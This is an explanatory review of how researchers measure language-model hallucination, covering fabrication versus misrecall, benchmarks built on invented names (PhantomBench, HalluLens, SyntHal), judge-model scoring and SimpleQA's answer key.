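# Measuring fabrication about real and unknown entities in language models, and telling invented detail from misremembered fact

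## What counts as invented detail and what counts as misremembering

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the program, called parameters. These parameters come to store a good deal of factual information, so most current models can name the capital of Peru or the author of *Middlemarch* without looking anything up. Models can also give a wrong birthplace for a minor poet, or the title of a book that nobody wrote, in the same tone as a correct answer. Researchers usually call such errors hallucinations.

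Many hallucinations concern an entity, meaning a particular named thing such as a person, organisation, place, event or work. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports how three popular models answered a question about the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Kalai is a real researcher and the dissertation exists, but none of the models gave the right title or year. ChatGPT gave a plausible title about boosting and online algorithms and dated it 2002, a year after the actual date.

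A model can give a wrong dissertation title in two ways. It may have no stored information about the dissertation and produce a title typical of such dissertations. This is fabrication, which means asserting a specific detail without any stored information that bears on it. Or the model may have the right title stored in its parameters but reproduce it incorrectly. This is misrecall, which means giving a wrong detail about a real entity on which the model does have stored information.

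Evaluations that try to tell invented detail from misremembering mostly ask closed-book questions, which the model must answer from its own parameters, without search or supplied documents. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) used closed-book questions in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* because the answers can then come only from stored knowledge. If the model could use a search engine, a right answer might show only that the search worked.

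### Existence and knowledge

Whether a model has information about an entity depends on the particular model, while whether the entity exists does not. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found that different models make errors on different questions, and they argue for building a separate test set for each model.

Whether an entity is real is a separate question from whether a model has usable information about it. An entity is unknown when the model has none, and most unknown entities are real. Most people who ever lived left too little text behind for any model to learn their birthdays, so a model that supplies a birthday for one of them is fabricating about a real person. A nonexistent entity is a name that testers made up and believe refers to nothing. It should also be unknown, unless the testers publish the name and a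 later model trains on it.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests from Meta, separates hallucination from factual error. It judges factuality against the world and hallucination against the model's training data or the text supplied to it. In one example, a model whose training data stop in September 2023 is asked to name the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo. That answer was false by the end of 2024, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it matched the model's training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. A model's warm description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, does count. Applying this distinction requires knowing what the training data contain, and Bang and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant text could be anywhere in them. For their tests on real subjects, they use Wikipedia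 and assume that most advanced models trained on it.

Knowledge also comes in degrees. Simhi and colleagues describe a spectrum from questions that a model barely associates with the right answer to questions that it strongly associates with it. They study only the two ends because errors in the middle are harder to explain. Knowledge is also better judged by detail than by person, since a model's parameters can encode a chemist's field of work but not her birth year. Any birth year the model then gives is a fabrication, even though it has learned something about her.

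### One question about two chemists

To sort the possible answers, suppose that Teodora Halvik was a minor industrial chemist, born in 1887, who published a few papers on dyes and received one short obituary. A tester asks a model "In what year was the chemist Teodora Halvik born?" and then asks the same question, word for word, about Renske Oldmaar, a name the tester made up. Both questions are presupposing prompts, which take the entity's existence for granted. Suppose also that a better-known chemist, Teodor Halvig, was born in 1878.

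| Outcome | Example answer | Does the entity exist? | Does the model have information that bears on the answer? | Is the detail true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Halvik was born in 1887." | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Abstention | "I have no information about a chemist of that name." | Either | Either | No detail given |
| Misrecall | "Halvik was born in 1878." | Yes | Yes, and it came out wrong | No |
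| Entity confusion | "Halvik was born in 1878." | Yes | Yes, about Halvig | True of Halvig only |
| Fabrication about a real entity | "Halvik was born in 1878." | Yes | No | No, except by luck |
| Acceptance of a nonexistent entity | "Oldmaar was born in 1878." | No | No | No true answer exists |

The first row includes "usually" because a fabricated detail can happen to be true. A model with no information about Halvik can still guess 1887, and the tester will mark it correct. Test designers therefore prefer facts that are hard to guess.

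Abstention covers answers that decline, profess ignorance, or say the entity may not exist. It is the right response to the question about Oldmaar. For Halvik, it is right if the model has nothing stored about her and unhelpful if it does. A flat statement that no chemist called Halvik ever lived is a false claim, not an abstention. Hedged guesses ("perhaps 1878, but I am not sure") are a borderline case, which Kim and colleagues group with abstentions under the heading of expressed uncertainty.

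Sorting answers by hand is slow, so researchers commonly use a second language model, called a judge, to grade them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) collected more than four million answers from 13 models and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each with a reference answer. It labeled answers as correct, incorrect, or partially correct (right, but more or less specific than the reference), with a fourth label for non-attempts and answers that could not be verified. Given the reference "1887", a judge can identify correct answers and abstentions, but it cannot separate wrong answers into invented and misremembered ones because it has no access to what the answering model had stored.

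Graders need to split longer answers into atomic claims, the smallest statements they can check separately, because one sentence can mix correct, misremembered and invented details. If the model writes that Halvik, born in 1878, was an industrial chemist with three patents on indigo, the occupation may be correct, the year misremembered and the patents invented. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) extracted 150 factual claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else about them online, and marked each claim true or false by hand.

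### Why one wrong answer cannot settle the label

The sentence "Halvik was born in 1878" appears in three rows of the table. The model may have stored 1887 and swapped two digits, attached Halvig's birth year to the wrong chemist, or had nothing stored and produced a reasonable year for someone who worked on dyes. Even an expert on the history of chemistry could not tell which happened from the sentence alone. The match with Halvig's birth year hints at entity confusion, but such coincidences are common because there are few plausible years.

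Calderon and colleagues use the real question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that fails to answer Oasis may never have stored the fact (an "empty shelf"), or it may have stored it in a form that leads from the band to the club but not from the club to the band (a "lost key"). An accuracy score counts both as errors.

A model's apparent certainty also doesn't show whether it invented a detail or misremembered one. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) classifies errors by both knowledge and certainty, and finds that models can be wrong with high certainty even on questions they answered correctly under plainer prompts. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer can be just as certain.

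To tell invented detail from misremembered fact, an evaluator needs evidence beyond a single answer, such as answers to rephrased versions of the question, the training data or the model's internal activations. Even then the label remains an inference. Kim and colleagues state that nobody can verify from outside whether a model possesses a piece of knowledge, because a fact that the model stored but cannot retrieve behaves like one it never learned. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, repeatedly asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B what the stard10 protein does. It is a real protein that carries lipids. The answers included inhibiting a growth-signalling pathway, regulating the cell's internal skeleton and interfering with the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, all of which look like fabrications. Another answer, regulating lipid metabolism in the liver, does not match the reference either, but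 it is at least about lipids, so it is hard to be confident that the model had stored nothing relevant.

### Why the difference matters

If Halvik's birth year is in the parameters, a better prompt or some extra computation may bring it out. If it is not, no amount of rephrasing will put it there, and the model should abstain or consult an outside source. (For Oldmaar an outside source can only show that there is nobody to find.)

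Simhi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a prompt instruction could correct both kinds of error. For each of three fairly small open models, they took 500 questions that the model got wrong although it could answer them under a neutral prompt, and 500 on which it had never produced the right answer. They then added an instruction to be entirely factual and precise. Depending on the model and the set-up, this corrected between 9 and 51 percent of the errors made despite knowledge, and at most about 3 percent of the others. The difference arose partly because the researchers had induced the first kind of error by changing the prompt, so another change of prompt was likely to undo some of them. In *HACK*, a later paper, Simhi and colleagues instead used steering, which alters the model's internal activations while it computes an answer. Steering reduced errors made despite knowledge by up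 to 22 percent and the others by less than 8 percent, a smaller gap in the same direction.

The comparison by Kim and colleagues is harder to dismiss as circular. They labelled an error recoverable if any rewording, change of instruction or change in the sampling settings produced the right answer, and persistent if none did. They then ran existing repair methods that were given only the original question. Seven methods based on uncertainty estimates corrected about 30 percent of the recoverable errors they detected and about 4 percent of the persistent ones. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected around 20 percent of the persistent errors. That is lower than one might expect from methods meant to supply the missing fact, and the researchers suspect that the retrieved material often does not contain it. Getting the models to abstain was easier. When the test included a prompt that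 invited the model to say "I don't know", the share of wrongly answered questions on which it stayed wrong and unhedged under every condition fell from 36 to 4 percent. A single hedged answer was enough to take a question out of that group, so the drop somewhat overstates how reliably the models abstain.

How much error should be treated as misrecall depends on the entities. Calderon and colleagues tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of them. The test was generous, counting a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the passage leading up to it. Yet the same models failed to recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts without "thinking", the intermediate reasoning that a model can generate before it answers. Across the models in the study, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored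 but could not recall directly. So for facts like these, a good part of the problem is retrieval. Halvik has no Wikipedia page, so there is no reason to assume that models have stored 95 percent of the facts about her.

### Hallucination, confabulation, fabrication

Studies define "hallucination" differently, so anyone comparing two of them has to check what each counts. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the older sense, text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source the program was given, as when a summary contains something the article did not. This sense doesn't obviously apply to closed-book questions, which have no source. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) adopts the broad recent sense, which covers any fluent text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. The Tokyo answer is a hallucination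 under this definition but not under Bang and colleagues' definition.

Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors the model states without hedging. They audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination should be kept apart from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. A study's hallucination rate, the share of answers it counts as hallucinations, can therefore change depending on how the study treats "I don't know", even if the model stays the same.

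"Confabulation" is a psychiatric term for false memories produced without intent to deceive. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) uses it as the official name for confidently stated false content in general, and mentions "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial synonyms. *Confabulation* (2024) reports that some writers favour the term because it signals that the output is not a fabrication, in the sense of a deliberate lie. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, however, uses both confabulation and fabrication to mean an answer given without the knowledge to support it.

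The two most exact definitions of confabulation nearly contradict each other. Farquhar and colleagues define it as an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, so that it changes with the random seed, a number that controls the randomness in the model's choice of words. Kim and colleagues define it as an error that no rewording or resampling corrects. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues would not count the wrong answer as a confabulation, because the model can also produce the right one. They would call it a semantic illusion, after the way people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah.

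## Prompts about entities that do not exist

If a tester asks a model for the birth year of a chemist who never existed, any year it gives is wrong. The tester can therefore use thousands of invented names without needing reference answers or experts to check the replies. The tester also knows in advance that the entity doesn't exist and, in most cases, that the model has no information about it. These advantages depend on the name not referring to anything real, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

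In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names into over 60,000 invented ones and kept only those that never occur in a very large collection of text. *HalluLens* (Bang and colleagues, April 2025) includes a test with two sets of names, one checked against databases and the other by web search. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SyntHal, which contains 3,000 questions about invented people, companies, landmarks and other things.

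### Making the names

Jung and Gonen invent names by recombining parts of real ones. Most of the real names are of events listed in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, such as festivals, elections, strikes and battles. Some are of creative works and places from PopQA, an older set of questions about lesser-known subjects. A program counts the two- and three-word strings that recur within each category. Strings that recur often, such as "Battle for" or "Methods in", become the frame of a new name, and less common ones, such as "Wagner" or "Intelligent Human", complete it. The resulting names include Battle for Wagner, for a historical event, and Methods in Intelligent Human, for a conference.

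More than half of PhantomBench consists of technical terms, which name general concepts rather than particular things. The program invents these terms by first splicing parts of real words, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term with spliced words, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".

Bang and colleagues built one set, MixedEntities, by swapping words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines until they had 2,000 invented names of each kind. One is "Penapis lusitanica", which looks like the Latin name of an animal. They built the other set, GeneratedEntities, by having language models produce names of businesses, events and branded products. Models often identify a name they generated as made up, so using a single generator would distort the comparison between models. The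 team therefore rotated three models, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo, with two proposing names and the third combining them. Each of the three rounds produced 650 names. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3 Sonnet as a generator did not change the ranking of the three models they compared.

To build SyntHal, Lu and colleagues had ChatGPT produce pools of first names, surnames and parts of company, landmark, star, product and superhero names. They manually removed malformed entries and obvious references to real entities, and kept the pools fixed after that. A program draws from the pools to assemble names such as Busu Bobaka, Dalete Systems and Tedoso Hall. SyntHal covers 15 relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive or a star and its constellation, and each relation has 200 names and one question template.

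Of the three benchmarks, only SyntHal measures how often models make up a father or a university for a person who does not exist. Seven of its 15 relations concern people. Jung and Gonen drew on PopQA but removed entries that probably referred to people, to avoid privacy problems, and *HalluLens* has no category for personal names.

*HalluLens* generates new names for each evaluation to reduce the risk that later models train on published ones. Jung and Gonen made their procedure reusable for the same reason, so other testers can produce new names from any list of real ones.

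### Checking that nothing has the name

PhantomBench checks each name by searching for the exact string in Dolma v1.7, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers, books, code and encyclopedias. Jung and Gonen ran the search with Infini-gram, a tool that quickly finds any sequence of words in a huge text collection. They searched for four capitalisations of every name and discarded the name if any of them occurred.

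Zero matches is good evidence that a name is at least very rare, but it does not prove that nothing has the name. A village festival may never have appeared in Dolma. Dolma's text ends in 2023, so a conference founded in 2025 would look invented. Jung and Gonen acknowledge both problems. An exact search can also miss a real event that people usually describe in different words. In any of these cases, the question would be about a rare entity instead of a nonexistent one, and the test would count a correct answer as a hallucination.

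Technical terms have a further problem, because a new combination of words can be meaningful even if nobody has written it down. One of PhantomBench's invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug against parasitic worms, and doctors have described skin damage in people who took it. Explaining the term as skin inflammation caused by levamisole is therefore sensible, but PhantomBench's rule treats any such explanation as a hallucination. Names of particular events and works are less prone to this problem, which is one reason to prefer the figures for entities over those for technical terms.

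Dolma is the training collection of OLMo-7B, one of the tested models, so zero matches means that the exact name did not occur in that model's main training text. The developers of the other models used different collections, so the search is only indirect evidence of whether those models have seen the name.

Bang and colleagues checked the MixedEntities names against the lists that supplied their parts. One is ITIS, a database of more than 145,000 taxonomic records, and the other covers 250,000 medicines. Biologists have described well over a million species, so a name's absence from ITIS is only weak evidence that the species does not exist. A random pairing of two Latin words will seldom match a real species, which is a stronger reason for confidence. For GeneratedEntities, they ran each name through a web search service and kept only names that did not appear in the results. This check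 is the most current, but it depends on what the search engine has indexed.

Lu and colleagues searched for each SyntHal name in Wikipedia's titles, in Wikipedia's full text and among the names and aliases in Wikidata. They also flagged near matches, such as a name that differs from a real one by an accent. They found no exact or near match for 2,995 of the 3,000 questions. The other five were about superheroes with names like Captain Lake, and the researchers kept them because so few could hardly change the results.

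For personal names, though, finding no match in Wikipedia is much weaker evidence that the person does not exist. One of Lu and colleagues' example questions is "Who is Emily Brown's father?" Many women have that name, and nearly all of their fathers are unnamed in Wikipedia, so this kind of audit can catch only well-known namesakes. Declining is still the right response, because the question does not specify which Emily Brown. But a model may decline because the name is ambiguous, without recognising it as invented. Stranger names such as Busu Bobaka avoid most of this difficulty, but they may also be easier to recognise as invented. Testers who want realistic names therefore have to accept some risk that they belong to real people.

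An invented name is a poor test if it doesn't read like a name. Jung and Gonen had two fluent English speakers rate 50 terms and 60 entities, a mix of invented and rare real ones, on five-point scales. The invented entities scored 2.64 for specificity and the real ones 3.62, a statistically significant difference. For plausibility they scored 3.71 and 4.29, a difference that was not significant in a sample this small. Some of the printed examples explain the low ratings. "Triathlon at the Shooting Championships" reads like a confused description, and "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital" like a name with its words in the wrong order. It is hard to say which way this pushes the results, because an odd name may make a model more cautious, while a vague one may lead it to explain the words as an ordinary phrase.

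### Scoring the answers

PhantomBench's hallucination rate is the share of all answers that do not abstain. A model that gives some account of 300 out of 1,000 invented events and abstains on the rest has a rate of 30 percent. *HalluLens* has a false acceptance rate, the share of answers that treat the invented thing as real instead of abstaining. SyntHal's hallucination rate is the number of answers that commit to a value, divided by the number of those answers plus refusals. All three are shares of all the questions asked, so a model that always declines gets the best possible score, zero. Both Gemma 2 models have a false acceptance rate of 0.00 on *HalluLens*'s invented medicines because they refuse every question about medicines, real or not.

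The scores differ most in how they treat hedged guesses. Jung and Gonen told their judge to count a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for context, objected to the question or answered a corrected version of it. Lu and colleagues told theirs to label any specific guess as a hallucination, even one like "I am not sure, but his name might be John". The same response could therefore count as an abstention in PhantomBench and a hallucination in SyntHal.

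*HalluLens* runs into the same difficulty with Claude models, which often express doubts while still accepting the name. Bang and colleagues quote an answer about the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei" that describes a flowering plant native to Mexico, then adds that this is about all the model can confidently provide. The model probably guessed Mexico from the name, since several real plants of Baja California have the epithet *brandegeei*, after a botanist who collected there. So the model may well have had stored information related to part of the name, even though the plant is invented. Recombined names make this kind of borrowing more likely, and some answers that benchmarks count as invention are closer to entity confusion.

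All three teams used a language model as the judge and compared its labels with human ones. In *HalluLens*, the judge was Llama 3.1 70B, and its labels matched the human ones on 94.77 percent of 440 answers from 11 models. That is good enough to separate a model that accepts most invented names from one that accepts few, but not to rank models that accept almost none. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, accepted 2.28 percent of the GeneratedEntities names, which is less than the 5.23 percent of answers on which the judge's labels differed from the human ones.

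PhantomBench's judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jung and Gonen had four people, one of them an author of the paper, label 120 answers, then applied the alternative annotator test. For each person, this statistical test compares how often that person and the judge agree with the other three people, with an allowance in the judge's favour. The judge passed the comparison with all four people. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also one of the models in the study, so it graded its own answers.

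Lu and colleagues used the same judge and found that it matched their own labels on all 200 answers they checked. They also wrote a simple program that labels an answer a hallucination unless it contains a phrase such as "I do not have information". The program agreed with the judge on 96.4 percent of 24,000 answers. Refusals are evidently easy to recognise in answers as short as SyntHal's.

These checks show only that the judges recognise abstention as people do. An answer can abstain and still contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers that counted as abstentions and found 23 that made specific claims about related things. They looked up these claims and found something false or nonexistent in 11 of the 23 answers. So about one in six of the inspected abstentions contained a hallucination that the hallucination rate did not count. Splitting each answer into atomic claims would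 catch such errors, but it would also require reference material, which invented names were supposed to make unnecessary.

PhantomBench also counts a reply as an abstention if it withholds the requested detail but still treats the thing as real, for instance by saying that it has no particular release date. Such a reply gives no false date, but it still implies that the thing exists. A finer classification of the same answers puts these replies in a separate category.

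### Asking outright and taking existence for granted

PhantomBench asks about each name in several ways. An existence question asks, "Is there anything called X?" The others ask what X means or refers to, when it happened or appeared, and where. Most of these are presupposing prompts. Jung and Gonen put all four kinds to six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which they call their core models.

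On average, the six models treated the invented thing as real in 16.2 percent of answers to questions about existence and 33.4 percent of answers to questions about meaning. Averaging the published figures gives about 22 percent for questions about dates and 29 percent for questions about places. These averages weight each of the 17 source categories equally, so the 28,000 terms from a single medical dataset do not dominate them. Rates varied far more between models than between kinds of question. Across all four kinds, the hallucination rate was 7.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3 percent for Gemma 3 12B.

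The pattern is similar for entities alone. The following table gives hallucination rates in percent for selected models on a subset of 1,200 invented events, works and places.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.0 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0 | 23.5 | 33.4 | 43.1 |
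| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15.2 | 66.8 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |

The clearest case is GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. When asked whether an invented event exists, it almost never says yes, but when asked where such an event took place, it supplies a location for four out of five. This matters because users who have picked up a wrong name somewhere rarely start by asking whether the thing exists.

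Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to fabricate when a question presupposes existence. This is true of most models in the table, but presupposition can't be the whole explanation. "When was X established?" presupposes that X exists more strongly than "What does X refer to?", yet the core models did better on dates than on meanings. Llama 3.1 8B even did better on dates than on existence. The difference is probably due in part to how much freedom a question leaves. A model can use the words in a name to invent a vague account of what it refers to, while a date has to be specific. Jung and Gonen offer a similar explanation for their results on additional questions about terms. Models hallucinated more on questions about a term's origin, uses or relation to other concepts, which allow many plausible answers, than on questions about dates and places. The soft definition of abstention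 may also inflate models' scores on dates, since a reply that X has no specific date can count as abstention.

*HalluLens* and SyntHal can't help separate these causes, because all their questions present the invented thing as real ("Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?") and no version first asks whether it exists.

### Larger models and models that reason

Larger models are not always better at recognizing that they have no information about a name. In PhantomBench, the Qwen 3 models improve with size only up to 14 billion parameters, and the 32-billion-parameter model does clearly worse. Llama 3 70B is also worse than its 8-billion-parameter relative on most questions. *HalluLens* reports the same reversal between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, with average false acceptance rates of 13.2 and 24.0 percent, but the 405-billion-parameter version had the lowest rate of all 13 models,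 at 6.9 percent. Llama 3.3 70B, a later model, had a rate of 40.8 percent. Size cannot explain the difference between the two 70B models in *HalluLens*, which points to differences in how the developers trained them. Llama 3.3 70B also declined far fewer questions about real subjects, so it seems more likely to answer in general.

The reasoning models in PhantomBench, which generate reasoning text before they answer, had higher rates than most of the others on everything except existence questions. Jung and Gonen also found that GPT-OSS 20B had lower rates with a medium amount of reasoning than with a low amount. For places, its rate on invented entities fell from 80.4 to 67.5 percent. But with medium reasoning the model often reached its length limit before it answered, and the rates cover only the prompts it finished. It completed 51.5 percent of the questions about the location of entities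 and 24.5 percent of those about the place of terms. The apparent improvement could come entirely from leaving out the unfinished prompts, if those were the ones on which the model would have invented something. With high reasoning it finished so few prompts that Jung and Gonen report no rates.

Specialised training gave mixed results. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, had a hallucination rate of 47.2 percent on invented medical terms, compared with 90.1 percent for the general model Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral 7B, another medical model, had a rate of 76.0 percent, compared with 66.8 percent for its general counterpart. SaulLM 7B, a legal model, had a rate of 89.7 percent on invented legal terms, compared with 63.8 percent for its general counterpart.

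The newest systems in PhantomBench are GPT-OSS and the Gemini 2.5 models, all from 2025, and *HalluLens* tested models from 2024 and earlier. Neither benchmark's rates show how often the frontier models of late 2026 fabricate.

### What moves the rates

Three small models appear in all three benchmarks, so comparing their results shows how much a rate depends on the test. The table gives each model's overall rate in percent.

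| Model | PhantomBench | HalluLens | SyntHal, with an instruction to answer briefly | SyntHal, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3 | 13.2 | 20.5 | 0.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 33.9 | 86.4 | 48.0 | 26.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.1 | 49.4 | 87.1 | 27.2 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest rate in every column. Qwen 2.5 7B's rate is almost as low as Llama's in PhantomBench but higher than Mistral's in SyntHal's main test, so quoting either figure as the rate at which Qwen 2.5 invents facts would mislead readers.

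Much of SyntHal's effect comes from an instruction in the main test, where Lu and colleagues told the models to answer with one short phrase. This leaves little room for explaining that the name is unfamiliar. Without that instruction, Qwen's rate fell from 87.1 to 27.2 percent. When the models were instead told to answer only if they knew and otherwise to say "I don't know", Qwen's rate fell to zero and Mistral's to 3.9 percent. So these models can decline to answer about unfamiliar names, but whether they do depends heavily on the prompt's instructions. These results don't show that the "I don't know" instruction is a complete remedy, because the test contains only invented names, and a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would also score zero. In PhantomBench, the models that abstained most on invented names tended to abstain more on real ones as well.

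The kind of name also matters. In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted 21.8 percent of invented medicines and 91.4 percent of invented bacteria. All 13 models accepted fewer names from GeneratedEntities than from MixedEntities; for GPT-4o, the rates were 18.7 and 65.9 percent. The Latin names consist of real parts and follow a strict pattern, so perhaps little about them looks wrong. But the two sets also differ in subject and in how the team made and checked them, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

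Lu and colleagues noticed that models readily give a country for a landmark that does not exist but more often decline to name the chief executive of a company that does not exist. They explain the difference by the relation the question asks about. A language model represents words as long lists of numbers called vectors, and for some relations a single general rule converts the subject's vector into something close to the answer's vector. Applied to an unfamiliar subject such as Tedoso Hall, the rule still leads to the region where the model represents countries, so the model can answer "United States". If no general rule exists, the model depends more on what it has stored about the particular subject, and a lack of stored information may be easier to detect.

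To measure this, the researchers took pairs of real subjects and answers and recorded the model's vectors for each, *s* for the subject and *o* for the answer. On three quarters of the pairs they fitted a rule of the form

ô = W*s* + b

in which the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every pair in the relation. They then applied the rule to the remaining quarter and calculated

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, *o*) − cos(*s*, *o*)].

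The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Δcos measures how much closer the rule comes to the true answer than the unaltered subject vector does. A relation with a high Δcos is close to linear. In Lu and colleagues' examples, the relation between a landmark and its country scores 0.94, and the one between a company and its chief executive scores 0.62.

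Across the 15 relations in SyntHal, higher linearity was associated with more invented answers in all four main models. The correlation was 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.60 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.66 for Gemma 7B and 0.84 for Mistral 7B. For two larger Mistral models, it was 0.90 at 24 billion parameters and 0.58 at 123 billion.

With only fifteen relations, the estimate is very uncertain. For Gemma 7B, resampling the relations gave a 95 percent interval from 0.19 to 0.95. A simpler explanation is that guesses come more easily for some relations, whatever the model's vectors look like. A landmark can only be on one of a few continents, while a company's chief executive could have almost any name. Lu and colleagues tested this with six controls for how many different answers each relation has and how evenly they are spread. Linearity still predicted invention under five of them, but the result was not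 statistically significant under the sixth, the effective number of answers, which discounts rare answers. The researchers accept that they have not fully separated the two explanations, and they claim only a correlation.

Their work also bears on what fabricated answers look like. Of the same four models' 13,960 wrong answers about real subjects, about 81 percent named the right kind of thing, such as a country, but the wrong one, for a landmark. This share was higher for linear relations, while for other relations the models more often named something that does not exist, such as "Salomon Menuhin" as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the one in the dataset, so some of the 13,960 may have been acceptable alternatives. An invented name is easier to catch by looking it up than a real but incorrect country, but catching it requires checking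 the answer as well as the question.

### A real entity with an invented work or event

Some questions combine a real name with something made up. Suppose a tester asks when Teodora Halvik, the minor dye chemist from the earlier example, published *Madder and Its Rivals*, a book the tester invented. Halvik is real and the model may have information about her, so the question's presupposition is only partly false, and the true part makes the rest more believable.

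PhantomBench contains items of this sort, although Jung and Gonen do not score them separately. One is the "Delta Air train crash", a name generated from a pattern that happened to pair a real airline with an invented accident. Three models were asked where it happened. Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name, the North Tarrytown train disaster. Mistral 7B answered that the incident was not widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on a specific date in 2017. Qwen 3 8B answered that no such event seemed to be well documented, but then described a Delta aircraft grounded in 2017 after a derailment near the airport in Atlanta.

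The tester can reasonably assume that a model has stored nothing about an invented person such as Renske Oldmaar. But any model has stored a great deal about Delta, so the location it gives may be entirely invented or taken from a real accident, as with wrong answers about real entities.

Verification also becomes harder. "Delta Air train crash" is as much a description as a name, so finding no exact matches in Dolma can't show that no train accident ever involved the airline. To be sure, the tester would have to know all of Delta's accidents. An invented title is easier to verify if the supposed author's complete bibliography is available, because the tester can check the title against it.

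The right response is also more specific. It should confirm what the model has learned about the person and express doubt that the book exists. If a model responds that it has no information about Halvik, it has abstained and would get full credit under PhantomBench's rule, but it may have left out facts it learned about her. A score for this kind of question would have to record both parts of the answer, which a single abstention label does not.

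The GeneratedEntities set in *HalluLens* comes close to this design because it places invented businesses in real cities and invented events in real countries. Bang and colleagues divided the places into three groups by how often they occur in books, and false acceptance was highest for the middle group. (They state the opposite in one sentence of their main text, but their appendix and their explanation both fit this reading.) They suggest that a model can detect its lack of information about obscure places and has enough information about famous ones to detect that something is missing, but cannot reliably tell what information it has about places in between. The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure what the models had stored about any of the places. They also did not ask about the same invented shop with and without a real city attached, which would show how much the real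 name adds to false acceptance.

### When the model can search

All these rates are for closed-book answers. Consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now often search the web before they reply. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching helped the models abstain on invented names in many cases, though they give no figures. An empty results page strongly suggests that a name refers to nothing. But a test with search mainly measures whether the search engine returns anything misleading and how the model responds to an empty result. Once the benchmark is published, the search may also return the benchmark itself.

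Search also leaves some users unprotected. Jung and Gonen point out that a model may invent details about a rare real name even when a search returns a few matches. They also note that searches in languages other than English may find too little about real entities, so the model abstains unnecessarily. For privacy reasons, hospitals and security agencies may not allow searches, and a model there has to rely on its parameters.

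## Short factual questions about real entities

A question about a real entity can have a right answer, so the tester needs an answer key. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI. One question is which American television station first broadcast the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). The testers know that the people, places and works in the questions exist, and the answer key shows whether the detail in a reply is true, but a wrong reply doesn't show whether the model had the information.

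### The answer key and the grades

For each question in SimpleQA, one annotator wrote the question and its answer and linked to a web page that supports the answer. A second annotator answered without seeing the first answer, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two agreed. The first annotator also saw replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a different question if none was wrong. The questions are therefore deliberately hard, and error rates on them don't show how often a model errs in ordinary use. After a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3 percent of the set is faulty. For instance, reputable sources disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

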